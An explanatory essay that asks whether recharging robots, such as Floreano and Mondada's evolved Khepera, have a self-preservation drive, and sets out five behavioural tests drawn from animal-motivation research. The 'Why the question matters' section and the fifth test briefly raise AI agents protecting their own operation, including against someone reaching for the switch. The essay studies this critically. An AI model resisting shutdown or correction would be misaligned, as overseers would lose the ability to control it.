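# Does a robot that recharges itself have a self-preservation drive?

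## Recharging robots and three ways to read what they do

A self-recharging robot is a mobile robot that returns to a power source on its own when its battery runs low. In one 1990s laboratory example, a round two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across starts on a charging area in the corner of a small walled arena. It drives off at once and crosses the arena in long, nearly straight runs, turning sharply near walls. It returns to the charging area with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for less than two more seconds of driving. It stays just long enough to turn round, then leaves again. Floreano and Mondada report this behaviour in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, and nobody had programmed the robot to look for the charger.

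Most robots that recharge themselves do so because a designer programmed or wired them to. In a few, the behaviour appeared during artificial evolution, in which a computer copies and varies the control programs that score best, or during learning, in which a single robot adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. A designer can explain what built-in recharging is for, but people can disagree about recharging that evolved or was learned. It may be a reflex that suits only one arena, a way of getting energy for some other purpose, or a very simple, early form of a goal of staying in operation.

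### Recharging by design

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two electromechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, and showed them to the press in 1949. A moderate light made a tortoise drive forward, and a very bright one made it swerve away. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside their hutch. The lamp was bright enough to repel a tortoise with a fresh battery. As the battery drained, the amplifiers behind the tortoise's photoelectric cell weakened, so the lamp no longer triggered the swerve and the tortoise could drive in. The charger would then hold it still until the battery was full, when the lamp would repel it again. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, found no record that the full cycle ever worked, although the usual story, as given in Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, is that the tortoises danced near the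 hutch until their batteries ran low and then went inside. Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, left alone, would "perish by the wayside". After the lamp set fire to the hutch, the replacement had a lamp but no new charger. Robot vacuum cleaners now routinely recharge themselves. According to iRobot's *How does my Robot Navigate?*, many Roomba models return to the dock when the battery is low, recharge, and resume cleaning where they left off.

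### Artificial evolution

Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines might be too hard to design by hand and that a process of mutation and selection could produce them instead. Researchers first tried this on the behaviour of autonomous robots in the early 1990s, as Floreano and Keller (2010) recount in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. They usually evolve the controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In these experiments, the controller is a small neural network, and its outputs are wheel speeds. The strengths of the network's connections determine how the robot responds to what it senses, and the list of those strengths is the robot's genome.

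The procedure starts with a population of perhaps 80 or 100 genomes filled with random numbers, so at first the robot moves more or less at random. The computer loads each genome into the robot and runs it for a fixed number of steps, while a formula called the fitness function scores the robot's behavior. Floreano and Mondada's experiments used a single physical robot for every run. Between runs, the computer turned the robot's wheels at random for five seconds so that its final position in one run would have little influence on the next score.

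Once every genome has a score, the computer performs selection, copying each genome into the next generation roughly in proportion to its fitness. High scorers get several copies and low scorers get few or none. The computer then pairs the copies and, with some fixed probability, performs crossover, cutting both lists of numbers at the same point and swapping the ends. This can combine useful settings from two parents. Finally, mutation makes small random changes to some of the numbers. The new population goes back into the arena, and the cycle repeats for a hundred generations or more.

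An early experiment by Floreano and Mondada, on steering round a looping corridor, shows how much depends on the score. At each step the robot earned

fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, counting direction, and i is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active. All three quantities run from 0 to 1. Because the terms multiply, a robot has to do well on all of them at once: standing still makes V zero, spinning on the spot at full speed makes the middle term zero, and pressing against a wall brings the last term close to zero. Smooth, collision-free driving evolved in under 100 generations, which at about 40 minutes each is less than three days.

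The robots evolved some behaviors that the fitness formula did not specify. The robot was circular and could drive equally well in either direction, and the formula scored both directions equally, but six of its eight proximity sensors were on one side. Controllers that drove with the other side in front tended to get stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population. The survivors also kept well below top speed. Floreano and Keller attribute this to the sensors, which refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, too slowly for a fast robot to detect a wall in time. A fitness function scores results without specifying how to achieve them, which is how recharging could later evolve under a score that rewarded speed and distance from walls but gave no points for reaching the charger.

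The controller never receives its own fitness score. The computer uses the score between trials to decide which controllers to copy, and the connection strengths stay fixed while the robot runs. So an evolved robot of this kind is not trying to raise its fitness. It has whatever responses selection happened to favour in its ancestors, and whether any of those responses amount to a goal is a separate question.

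### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the individual robot changes through its own experience. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The action leads to a new state and a number, called the reward. Over many trials, a learning rule adjusts the robot's choices to increase the total reward it collects over time. An action that brings no reward by itself can therefore be worth learning if it makes later rewards possible.

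A reward scheme can reward recharging directly, or recharging can just help the robot earn other rewards and avoid penalties. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe a robot that receives a reward of 100 for any move that connects it to its charger and zero for everything else. In another teaching example, a robot that collects empty drink cans earns one point per can and loses three if its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it, while recharging earns nothing. Both robots should learn to return to the charger, but docking is the Auckland robot's whole task, while it only allows the can collector to keep collecting and avoid the penalty.

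*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) ties the reward to the robot's internal energy balance. Its simulated robots learned to keep that balance near a set level, rather than keep the battery full, in arenas whose stations charged at different rates. In one version, the robot spent more of its time near the station that gave the least charge. Its behavior also depended heavily on where it started in the arena, which gives some reason to doubt that it had learned one general strategy for managing energy.

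Kenji Doya and colleagues in Japan developed the Cyber Rodents, a colony of small wheeled robots that could capture battery packs from the floor and exchange "genes" by infrared. OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group* describes the project as combining learning and evolution.

### The reflex, instrumental and survival readings

On the reflex reading, recharging is a fixed response to cues that happened to lead to the charger during training, such as a lamp above it. If an experimenter moves the charger but leaves the lamp in place, the robot should drive to the lamp and run out of power.

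On the instrumental reading, the robot seeks energy because it serves another goal, such as covering more ground or collecting more cans. If the charger moves, the robot should look for it as long as the extra driving would advance that goal more than the search would set it back. If more driving would no longer advance the goal, the robot should let its battery go flat.

On the survival reading, the robot recharges because it has a simple form of the goal of staying in operation. If so, it should look for the moved charger even when it has no task left, and give up part of a task if the search requires it.

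Moving the charger is thus a fair test of the reflex reading, but it does little to separate the instrumental reading from the survival reading unless the experimenter also takes away the task. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2007) describes a later variant of the Lausanne recharging experiment in which the charging area, marked by a light, appeared at a random place in each round of testing. A robot could still find it by reflex, steering towards the light whenever its battery was low. To test the reflex reading, the experimenter therefore has to break the link between the charger and its cue.

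A robot's failure to find its charger is ambiguous as well. According to iRobot, Roomba Essentials models return to where they started whether or not a dock is there, and because they follow the wall home, they never find a dock that is not on an exterior wall. iRobot's *Does Not Return Home, All Roomba® Models* says that a robot picked up and moved mid-job will have trouble finding its dock. These failures are much what the reflex reading predicts, but a robot with a survival goal and no means of searching would fail in the same way. More expensive models go straight to the dock because they have a camera and a stored map that includes its location, not because they care more about staying charged. Any result with a moved charger has to be interpreted in light of what the robot can sense and remember.

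Different readings may fit different robots. The tortoises fit the reflex reading. Their builder, Walter (1953), called the machine "a model of elementary reflex behaviour" in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*. It had a light receptor and a touch receptor, but no battery gauge. The can collector's design almost guarantees that it fits the instrumental reading, since its reward depends on cans and rescues.

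A single robot can also fit more than one reading. An evolved controller might consist entirely of fixed responses to light and battery level, which makes its mechanism a reflex. But it might also have spread through the population because recharging gave its ancestors more time to score, which makes the instrumental reading fit its history. The instrumental and survival readings are even harder to distinguish when an empty battery ends the trial, as it did in Lausanne. The robot there had to keep operating to keep scoring, so both readings predict the same behaviour as long as the arena and task stay as they were in training.

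### Why the question matters

People sometimes cite these robots as early cases of machines that preserve themselves although nobody asked them to, and the researchers' own language encourages that reading. Floreano and Mondada call finding the charger and returning to it in time "sub-goals created by the agent itself", and describe behaviour evolved this way as necessary for survival. They also argue that stimulus and reaction alone cannot explain what the robot did, because its network had evolved an internal representation of the arena. Doya introduces the Cyber Rodents as a way to study agents under the constraints of "self-preservation and self-reproduction". OIST reports newer work on how rewards evolve when survival, death and reproduction depend on an agent's internal energy level.

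If that language is literally true, a very small neural network acquired a survival goal from a score for driving fast and avoiding walls. The experiment would then be a modest physical precedent for the claim that AI agents will come to protect their own operation whatever their task. If the reflex reading is right, the experiment shows only that selection fits behaviour closely to the environment in which selection happens, which is interesting but not much of a precedent for that claim.

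People readily describe robots as if they had motives, so these descriptions can't settle whether a robot has a self-preservation drive. MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* describes a visit to the Cyber Rodents, where some robots were foraging for fresh batteries while another sat still. "That one is lazy," Doya said, explaining that it did not use energy to get a reward. The robot's inactivity could be explained by a weak survival goal, a low estimate of the available reward, or a set of learned responses that nothing in view had triggered.

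## What would count as a self-preservation drive

Whether a recharging robot has a self-preservation drive depends partly on how we define the term. Psychologists argued for much of the twentieth century over when to credit a rat with a drive or a goal, and their definitions and experiments apply fairly well to robots. The relevant terms, roughly from the loosest criteria to the strictest, are reflex, homeostatic regulation, drive, goal-directed action and self-preservation drive.

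### Reflexes and homeostatic regulation

A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus. A puff of air makes an animal blink whether it is hungry or full. Animals can also learn reflexes, as Pavlov's dogs did when they came to salivate at a sound that preceded food. Reflexes alone can't explain most animal behaviour, because an animal in the same surroundings may do one thing today and the opposite tomorrow. *Histamine and motivation*, a review of a brain chemical's role in appetites, gives this as the reason scientists need a concept of motivation.

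A response that varies with the body's condition can still be a reflex. Grey Walter meant the tortoises to respond to their lamp differently as they ran low on power, but the battery acted as a second stimulus. A response with any number of inputs is still a reflex if the same inputs produce the same movement regardless of what the movement leads to.

Homeostatic regulation keeps an internal quantity, such as body temperature or blood sugar, close to a certain level by correcting departures from it. Reflexes can make these corrections, as when a mammal shivers in the cold and sweats or pants in the heat. Berridge's review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) covers both setpoints and settling points. A setpoint is a target that the system compares with the current level, while a settling point is a level at which opposing influences happen to balance. For example, water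 in a leaking bucket under a running tap stops rising when the leak matches the flow, but the bucket has no target. A robot whose battery never falls below a tenth of its capacity might have a target level, or it might just follow a route that brings it back to the charger before then.

### Drives

Regulation leaves much of what people and animals do unexplained. The University of Sussex's *Motivated behaviour* notes that people eat and drink for reasons other than lack of nutrition and dehydration. Psychologists first tried to explain the rest with the idea of a drive. Robert Woodworth brought the word into American psychology in 1918, borrowing it from mechanics, where the drive is the energy that makes a mechanism run.

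Clark Hull built a theory around the concept of drive in the 1940s. A biological need, such as a lack of food, produced drive, which energised whatever the animal was doing, from restless wandering to a well-practised lever press. Drive was unpleasant, and reward was the reduction of drive (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*). On Hull's view, a robot could fairly easily have a drive. It would need a battery that runs down, something that makes it more active as this happens, and a way of strengthening whatever it did just before the battery recharged.

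Findings in rats conflicted with drive-reduction theory. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, explains that hunger and thirst favour behaviour that suits the particular need, rather than increasing activity in general. Rats will also work for saccharin, although it contains no usable energy and so cannot reduce a need for food. LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, counts this finding among those that led psychologists away from drive reduction.

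In 1960, the ethologist Robert Hinde criticised the idea that a drive is a form of energy. In several theories of the time, including Konrad Lorenz's, motivation builds up like fluid in a tank and drains away through action. Hinde objected that such models encourage people to confuse the energy in the model with physical energy. They also misdescribe how behaviour ends. An animal running from a predator stops when it reaches cover, though it may still be able to run much further.

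Hinde's warning against treating a drive as energy that builds up and needs discharging applies especially to robots, because they do carry a store of energy. A battery at a tenth of its charge has less energy to move the robot than a full one. If the robot then returns to its charger, the cause must be a signal about the battery that changes the controller's output, not a build-up of energy.

Most researchers now explain motivation through incentives, which are things that attract or repel, and bodily states that change how strongly they do so. In LeDoux's examples, a hungry rat presses a bar for food more when it gets a cue for food, slightly less so when the cue is for water, and less than usual when the cue signals a shock. A strong enough food cue can make even a full rat start eating.

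A drive here means an internal state that changes with a need and alters how attractive a particular kind of thing is. Sweating regulates temperature without changing what an animal seeks, so it requires no drive. Unlike a two-input reflex, a drive should change the response to any cue for the needed thing, including cues the animal has only just learned.

### The salt-appetite experiment

One way to test for this kind of drive is to give an animal a need it has never had before, then show it a cue that matters only because of that need. A need for salt suits this test. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty.

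In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with small tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall and a particular sound played, the rat received a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

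One night the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that strong salt now tasted good. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

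The other two levers served as controls. The rats were no more interested in the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one, so the injections had not made levers attractive in general. When the experimenters repeated the test after five days of free access to salt, the rats had lost most of their interest in the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

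Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula, which in simplified form is

pull of the cue now = learned value + log κ + γ × value of what comes next

κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain and body, and γ (gamma) discounts later events. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the learned value does not change. A larger κ can make a negative value positive. If the learned value were −2 and log κ rose to 3, the first two terms would add up to +1, and the rat would approach what it used to avoid.

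A small neural network could easily do that addition. It could even reverse its response to a lamp when its battery ran low, simply because selection had favoured ancestors that did so. The rats' salt appetite also evolved, since wild animals often run short of sodium, but nobody calls it a mere reflex for that reason. The result is impressive because the rats combined the new state with something they had learned over the previous days about an arbitrary metal lever. A robot would match them if it learned during its own run that some new cue led to energy, and then approached that cue the first time it needed energy.

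The experiment has limits as a standard. Robinson and Berridge accept that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats see another lever as worth approaching. The rats also approached the salt lever without ever having done anything to get salt. When rats have to perform a learned action to get salt, they usually don't do it in the new state until they have tasted salt again.

### Goal-directed action

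That failure shows the difference between being drawn to a cue and acting for a goal. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a goal-directed agent, in crude terms, as one that does something because it thinks this will bring about an outcome it currently wants. Dickinson and Balleine turned this idea into two criteria that an experimenter can test by observing a rat's behavior. An action must meet both criteria, which *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) states as sensitivity to changes in the causal relation between an action and its consequences, and sensitivity to changes in the value of those consequences.

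Contingency degradation is the experiment that tests the causal criterion. Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes it using two probabilities: p(O|A), the probability that outcome O follows when the animal performs action A, and p(O|no A), the probability that O occurs when the animal does not. Suppose a rat has a 0.2 chance of a food pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets until the chance is 0.2 whether or not the rat presses. Pellets follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer affects the rat's chance of getting one. A rat that presses to get food should stop, and it should stop sooner if free pellets become more likely than earned ones, because pressing then reduces the food it gets.

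To test the value criterion, the experimenter makes the outcome less valuable to the animal. In an early experiment by Adams, described in *Investigating habits*, animals learned to press a lever for food and later received the food together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. When they returned to the lever, those with moderate training pressed less. The lever delivered no food during this test, because otherwise the animals could have learned during the test itself that pressing now had a nasty result. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a gentler version in which an animal learns one action for pellets and another for sugar water, and then gets as much as it wants of one of the two.

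After enough practice, rats fail both tests. Balleine explains that the action becomes a habit, controlled by the surroundings in which the rat has performed it rather than by its consequences. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as actions performed without the goal in memory. The same rat can therefore press the same lever for a goal early in training and out of habit later. An evolved robot whose ancestors spent a hundred generations in one arena may be more like the overtrained rat, although the comparison is loose because the robot's behavior comes from selection rather than practice.

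An action can also fail the tests without being a habit or a reflex. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the animal may be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble connecting what it knows about an outcome with how much it wants it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions will look like habits if the experimenter doesn't reduce the outcome's value enough. The equivalent precaution with a robot is to check that its sensors detect the change at all.

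In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, made them less hungry, and then tested them without delivering any pellets. The change in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. In *Motivational control of goal directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine propose that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state. An animal's response to cues can change with its bodily state without this experience, which fits the salt lever result. Rats therefore make the same mistake as a robot that keeps charging at its usual rate in an unfamiliar condition, which makes it even harder to justify a strict standard for robots.

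### Hunger is not a wish to survive

A rat can have a drive for food, and press a lever as a goal-directed action to get it, without having any goal of staying alive, even though eating has that effect.

LeDoux argues that the mammalian brain has several "survival circuits", each of which detects one kind of challenge or opportunity and organises a response. These include at least circuits for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, temperature and reproduction, and some probably divide further. The circuits affect one another. A tone that a rat has learned to associate with a shock suppresses its feeding, but eventually the risk of starvation outweighs the risk of harm and the rat goes out to forage.

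None of the survival circuits on LeDoux's list is for survival in general. The list includes reproduction, which does not keep the individual alive and often endangers it. Natural selection kept these circuits because animals that had them left more descendants, and an animal can benefit from all of them without representing its own survival.

LeDoux defines survival circuits by what they achieve rather than the movements they produce, since a horse runs from danger, a bat flies and a seal swims. This makes the definition easier to apply to a robot that moves on wheels. He also keeps feelings out of the definition. Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, rejects his new vocabulary and thinks words like "fear" should refer to motive states, with or without a feeling. Berridge argues that emotional reactions can occur unconsciously even in people.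 The three disagree about what to call these states, but all allow us to study what a state does before settling whether anyone feels it, and we can study a robot's drive the same way.

A self-preservation drive is an internal state that moves an agent to protect its own continued operation, by various means and against various threats. Someone who gives up smoking, wears a seat belt and keeps food in the house, all to stay alive, has such a drive in a strict sense, because a single aim explains all three behaviors. A rat may have one only in a looser sense, as a set of separate states that together protect it from most of the dangers it is likely to meet.

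It would be unfair to hold robots to the strict sense if we don't hold rats to it, so a set of states should count as a self-preservation drive. But the set has to cover more than one kind of threat. A robot that manages its energy flexibly but does nothing else to protect itself has at most something like hunger.

### Five tests for a recharging robot

The definitions lead to five questions that an experimenter can put to a robot by changing something and watching what it does.

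1. Does its behaviour depend on its own energy level? The experimenter can hold the battery reading at full while the battery drains, or make it read low just after a charge. A robot that heads home at the usual moment anyway is relying on something else, such as a fixed route.
2. Does it find other means when the usual route fails? The experimenter can block the way, move the charger without its lamp, or offer a second source of energy.
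3. Does it notice that charging no longer restores energy? This is contingency degradation with a charger in place of a lever.
4. Does it still charge when charging no longer serves its task? This corresponds to devaluation: energy has lost whatever value it had for the robot's other purposes.
5. Does it act against other threats to its operation, such as overheating, a jamming wheel or someone reaching for the switch?

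When the third test is done with rats, the experimenter gives them free food. Giving a robot free power everywhere in the arena would keep its battery full, so even a plain reflex triggered by a low battery would stop. A dead charger is better because it removes only the effect of docking, while the battery stays low and the cues stay in place.

| Test | Reflex reading | Instrumental reading | Survival reading |
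|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensing its energy | Yes or no: the battery reading may be one of the cues | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Varying the means | No: it goes where the old cue leads | Yes, while more energy would help the task | Yes, with or without a task |
| 3. Noticing that charging no longer works | No: it keeps returning to the dead charger | Yes: it tries another source or spends what is left on the task | Yes: it tries another source or saves what is left |
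| 4. Charging when it no longer serves the task | Yes, as long as the cues are there | No | Yes |
| 5. Meeting other threats | Only those for which it has a ready response | Yes, if the threat would set back the task | Yes, even if the task would lose nothing |

The fourth test separates the instrumental reading from the survival reading, but a robot driven by reflex would behave the same way as one with a survival goal. The test is therefore informative only for a robot that has already done well on the second and third tests. It is also awkward to run on an evolved controller, which never receives its fitness score. If the experimenter stops scoring the robot for driving, the robot senses no change and will carry on as before, whichever of the three readings is correct. The robot needs a signal it can detect that the task is over, and it must have had some way to learn what that signal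 means.

The fifth test has a similar weakness while the robot has work to do, because a broken robot can't finish its task. The test is more revealing once the robot has no task left. The threat also has to be new. The Lausanne robots that steered round a corridor kept away from walls because the fitness function penalised closeness to them, so their behaviour is not evidence of a wider concern with damage.

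### A thermostat, a vacuum cleaner, a bacterium and a rat

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature around a real setpoint, but an ordinary wall thermostat does nothing to maintain its own power supply. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and has no other way to warm the room. It fails all the tests that apply to it, which is a fair result for a device that regulates but has no drive.

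A docking vacuum cleaner does surprisingly well on these tests. It returns to its dock when its battery is low, so it passes the first. A model with a camera and a map can also get around furniture on the way. Many models return to the dock after finishing a job, when there is no floor left to clean, and have sensors on the underside that stop them from driving off stairs. On paper, these behaviors pass the fourth test and part of the fifth.

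But a designer foresaw each of those situations and supplied a rule for it. The vacuum cleaner's score is therefore better evidence of its designers' foresight than of a drive. A robot's score would be similarly weak evidence of a drive if the robot had met every test situation during evolution or learning. The tests are informative only when the change is new to the robot, just as the salt experiment depended on rats that had never been short of salt.

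The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so on average it moves toward more sugar. If an experimenter moves the sugar, this simple form of search will tend to bring the bacterium to it from wherever it is, so the bacterium passes an easy version of the second test with no map and very little memory. Bacteria also move away from harmful chemicals. LeDoux (2022) suggests in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that the ability to detect and respond to danger may go back to the beginning of life.

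The bacterium does badly on the third test. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. It responds to what its receptors detect, whether or not it gains any energy. The fourth test hardly applies, because a bacterium has no task apart from living and dividing.

A hungry rat gives mixed results too. Its eating depends on its energy level most of the time, but a food cue can make it eat when it is full, and when its hunger drops, it may press a lever for food as much as before until it has tried the food while less hungry. It does best on the test of varying the means. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-depleted rats pressed a lever that had once delivered salt, drank more of an almond or banana solution that they had tasted together with salt, or went back to a place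 where they had found salt. On the third test, a moderately trained rat stops pressing a lever that no longer makes a difference, but an overtrained one keeps pressing. Rats also keep working for saccharin, a mistake much like the bacterium's.

The fourth test is hard to apply to rats, because eating is not a means to some job that an experimenter could take away. On the fifth test, a rat responds to the smell of a cat, to heat and to thirst, and it learns to avoid a taste that was followed by nausea, but it does so mostly through separate circuits. It may come closest to a general concern with staying alive when it is hungry enough to leave cover with a predator nearby, which LeDoux explains by the balance between feeding and defence.

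## The robot that evolved to recharge without being told to

Floreano and Mondada's recharging robot grew out of their corridor experiment. In that experiment, they first tried a shorter formula without the term for straight driving. Mondada and Floreano's *Evolution of neural control structures* reports that this formula produced robots that turned in circles almost as wide as the open space allowed. Circling scored well because the wheels turned fast and the robot kept clear of the walls, but it wasn't the behaviour the researchers wanted, so they added a penalty for turning.

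For the next experiment, Mondada and Floreano dropped the penalty and gave the robot a battery that ran down and a corner where it could recharge. They wanted to see whether more complex behaviour would evolve under a simpler fitness function. They explain that animals have internal drives that they must satisfy to survive. Their earlier robot had no needs, and the fitness function had been an artificial substitute for such drives.

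### The arena, the battery and the network

The robot was a Khepera, a 70-gram research robot. Its arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres and had a grey paper floor. In one corner stood a tower 25 centimetres high with 15 small lamps, the only light in the room. Floreano and Mondada marked the charging area by painting the floor under the tower black, to about 8 centimetres from the corner.

The black patch stood in for a real charger that the laboratory was still building, and the battery was a number in the computer. The number started at full and fell by the same amount at each step, reaching zero after 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. It returned to full whenever the robot passed over the patch. An overhead cable supplied the robot's actual power and connected it to the workstation that ran its neural network.

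Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time. The Khepera's own battery lasts about 40 minutes and takes another 30 to recharge, and they estimated that using it would have lengthened the evolutionary run from ten days to about six years. The robot was therefore never in danger of losing power. When the simulated battery reached zero, the computer ended the trial and went on to the next genome. It also ended every trial after 150 steps, because a robot that kept recharging could otherwise have run forever. Floreano and Keller point out that a robot had to return to the charging area at least twice to last all 150 steps.

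The network had 12 inputs. Eight came from proximity sensors, which detected walls up to 4 or 5 centimetres away, and two from light sensors on opposite sides of the body. Another came from a sensor underneath the robot that detected whether the floor was black or grey, and the last was the battery level. The inputs fed five intermediate units, called hidden units, which fed two outputs that set the wheel speeds.

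The hidden units were also recurrent, meaning each received the activity of all five from the previous step. This gave the network a short memory, so the same sensor readings could lead to different movements depending on what had just happened. The genome held 102 numbers: 60 connections from inputs to hidden units, 25 among the hidden units, 10 from hidden units to wheels, and a threshold for each of the seven units.

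All 102 numbers started at random values, including the connections from the battery and light sensors. Nothing linked a low battery to the lamp, or the lamp to the black floor. But the designers had supplied everything that recharging would require, including a battery gauge and a bright lamp directly over the charging area, so evolution only had to produce connections that used them.

### Why selection favoured recharging

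At each step the robot earned

fitness = V × (1 − i)

where V and i stand for wheel speed and closeness to a wall, as in the corridor formula. The robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. It would have earned almost nothing there anyway, because the patch was small and the walls of the corner were so close. The computer added up the points for the whole trial and divided the total by 150, however long the robot had actually lasted.

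Suppose a robot earns 0.6 at every step it spends driving in the open. If it never recharges, it drives 50 steps and scores 50 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.20. If it recharges in time and spends only 10 of its 150 steps on the black patch, it scores 140 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.56. A robot that drives to the patch in 10 steps and stays there also lasts all 150 steps but scores only 0.04.

| What the robot does | Steps it lasts | Steps that score | Fitness |
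|---|---|---|---|
| Drives until the battery is empty | 50 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Recharges quickly and goes on driving | 150 | 140 | 0.56 |
| Reaches the charging area and stays there | 150 | 10 | 0.04 |

These scores are illustrative but realistic, since Floreano and Mondada estimated that the best achievable fitness in this arena was about 0.7. With a gap this large, a controller that happened to cross the black patch and keep driving would leave more copies than one that drove equally well but missed it.

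This advantage depends on dividing each total by 150. If the computer had instead divided by the number of steps each robot lasted, the robot that never recharged would have scored 0.60 and the one that recharged would still have scored 0.56. Selection would then have worked slightly against recharging. So the score contained no instruction to recharge, but the experimenters had set it up to reward a longer working life.

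A robot might also put off recharging until the last moment because each visit takes a few steps that earn no points. A robot that returns with a tenth of its charge left drives for about 45 steps per charge, while one that returns at half charge drives for 25 and has to make nearly twice as many visits. The second robot would be safer but would score a little less. Someone designing a robot mainly to stay in operation would probably give it a larger reserve.

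### Ten days in a dark room

Floreano and Mondada left the robot running and watched its progress from a workstation, going in only to replace burned-out lamps. Each generation of 100 controllers took about 45 minutes at first, and longer once some of them began to find the charging area. The average and best scores rose steadily over 240 generations and were still rising when the experiment stopped. Mondada and Floreano report that the best controllers reached the limit of 150 steps after about 150 generations. Over the last 90 generations, the robot also spent less and less time on the charging area.

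When Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment from different random numbers, the robots did about as well after only 150 generations. Seth, in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, evolved the same kind of behaviour in simulation, using the same network layout and a score that also combined speed with distance from walls. When the simulation included plenty of random noise, the resulting controllers also worked on real Kheperas without further adjustment.

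However, the detailed findings about the original robot come mostly from a single controller, the best of the last generation. They show what evolution can produce under this score, but not how often.

### What the robot did

Floreano and Mondada studied this controller using methods borrowed from people who study animals. They fitted the robot with a "helmet" that picked up laser signals and worked out its position, then recorded its path, battery level and the activity of its hidden units as it drove. The controller never received the position.

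The robot usually made three or four turns at the walls, always to the right, before heading for the charging area. Its route varied even when it started from the same place, because of sensor noise, friction and the changing state of the network. Mondada and Floreano found that it spent about 90% of its time outside the charging area.

Published accounts differ on how close the robot came to running out of charge. Floreano and Mondada originally put the remaining charge at about a tenth, or five steps. Their later review, *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives two or three steps for the best robots on arrival. Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* gives about 2%, or one step. The reserve was very small on any of these figures, as we would expect from the scoring.

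The clearest evidence that the robot used its battery reading comes from a test that varied its starting charge. The experimenters placed the robot at four points equally far from the charging area, once with a full battery and once with at most six steps of charge left. It avoided the charging area when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. The starting points were the same in both conditions, so a fixed route can't account for the difference.

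This robot therefore passes the first of the five tests, which is whether it senses its own energy. A robot with a two-input reflex that turned it away from the lamp when its charge was high and towards the lamp when its charge was low would also pass.

Floreano and Mondada started the robot from many places in the arena, facing various directions, and from a few combinations of place and direction it missed the charging area on its first trip. Most of the misses were within a few millimetres, and the worst was 3 centimetres. If the robot was already moving when it came to one of these places, it could still reach the charging area, which they attribute to the memory in its recurrent connections. Once it had found the charging area, it returned repeatedly.

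Floreano and Mondada then switched off the lamp. The robot still drove across the arena and turned at the walls, although its paths curved more than usual. It circled in the middle of the arena for the last 18 steps before its battery ran out. Since 18 steps use about a third of a full charge, they concluded that the robot normally begins to plan its way back when it has about that much charge left, before its last turn at a wall.

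The test shows that the robot's behaviour changed well before the battery was nearly empty. The claim that the robot was planning is an interpretation, and so is the paper's suggestion that it was probably circling to find a light. A network that steers towards the brighter side when its battery is low might also circle in complete darkness, since it would have no light signal to make it straighten out. Later tests with a moved light or a disabled charger provide more evidence.

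### The unit that followed the battery

One of the five hidden units, which Floreano and Mondada call v_h4, behaved differently from the rest as the battery ran down. While the robot drove with plenty of charge, the unit's activity stayed low except for a couple of steps after each turn. Once the battery fell to a critical level, the unit's activity climbed until the robot reached the charging area. Two other units were active nearly all the time except close to walls, and probably handled straight driving and obstacle avoidance.

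The recordings show only that v_h4 became more active at the same time as the robot turned for home. They don't establish that it works like hunger, which rises with a need and changes behavior. Floreano and Mondada don't report switching off this unit alone to see whether the robot stopped returning. When they cut all the recurrent connections, the robot could no longer even navigate properly, so the memory mattered, but that experiment doesn't show what any one unit did with it.

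They also measured the unit's response at regularly spaced points in the arena, taking a single reading at each with the battery full or low and the robot facing towards the light or away from it. To keep the robot's recent history from affecting these readings, they held the signals from the recurrent connections at their average values.

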